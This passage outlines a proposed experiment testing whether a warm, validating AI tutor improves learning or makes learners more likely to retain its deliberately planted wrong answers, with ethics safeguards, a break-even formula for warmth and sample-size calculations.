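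Both versions of the tutor would address the learner as "you" and give hints from the same checked collection, under the same rule for when to give them. The warm version would add praise, empathy and validation. In groups 2 and 4, about one in twenty of the tutor's answers would be wrong, which is more realistic than one in two. The researchers would write the errors in advance and vary which topics contained them, so that the effect of a difficult topic couldn't be mistaken for the effect of an error.

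During the course, the researchers would record whether learners used each of the tutor's wrong answers in their next piece of work. Two weeks after access to the tutor ended, everyone would take an unaided test with new problems on every topic. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show whether warmth improves learning when the tutor is right. Comparing groups 2 and 4 would show whether warmth makes learners more likely to retain false explanations. A fifth group with only a textbook would help show whether using either tutor left learners less able to work alone.

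Teaching people false statements for weeks raises an ethical problem. Participants should be adults who have agreed to receive some wrong answers, the subject should be one where mistakes do no harm, and the researchers should correct every error after the final test. Schools in England would be a poor setting because the Department for Education expects products not to deceive or mislead users.

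The results would also let a developer work out when warmth is worthwhile. Let *g* be the gain in test scores from warmth on topics the tutor taught correctly, *l* the loss on topics where it made an error, and *e* the share of topics with an error. If both versions make the same number of errors, warmth helps overall when

(1 − *e*) × *g* > *e* × *l*

which is the same as

*e* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

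For example, if warmth produces a gain of 0.1 standard deviations on topics the tutor gets right and a loss of 0.4 on topics where it makes errors, warmth helps overall as long as the tutor makes errors on fewer than 20 percent of topics. If warmth training adds errors, the developer can measure the increase without testing on students and subtract the harm it would cause from the overall benefit.

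The number of learners depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of size *d* with the usual significance threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. For *d* = 0.3, the formula gives 15.68 / 0.09, or about 175 learners.

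| Effect to detect (*d*) | Learners per group | Total for four groups | Per group, to show that warmth's effect differs with and without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 700 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 1,560 | 785 |

The values in the last column are twice as large because they concern the difference between two uncertain effects. An effect of 0.2 is a sensible target because the benefits of conversational wording seem to shrink in longer lessons.

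Testing learners before the course could reduce the required sample. If these scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them cuts the sample roughly in half. Assigning whole classes to a version would increase it, because classmates tend to have similar scores. With 25 students per class and a typical degree of similarity, the 175 learners needed per group could become about 600, so assigning learners individually would be better.

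The researchers should also ask people who stop using the tutor to take the final test. A warm tutor might keep struggling learners who would have quit with a neutral one. If the analysis included only people who finished, these learners' lower scores could make the warm tutor look worse at teaching than it was.
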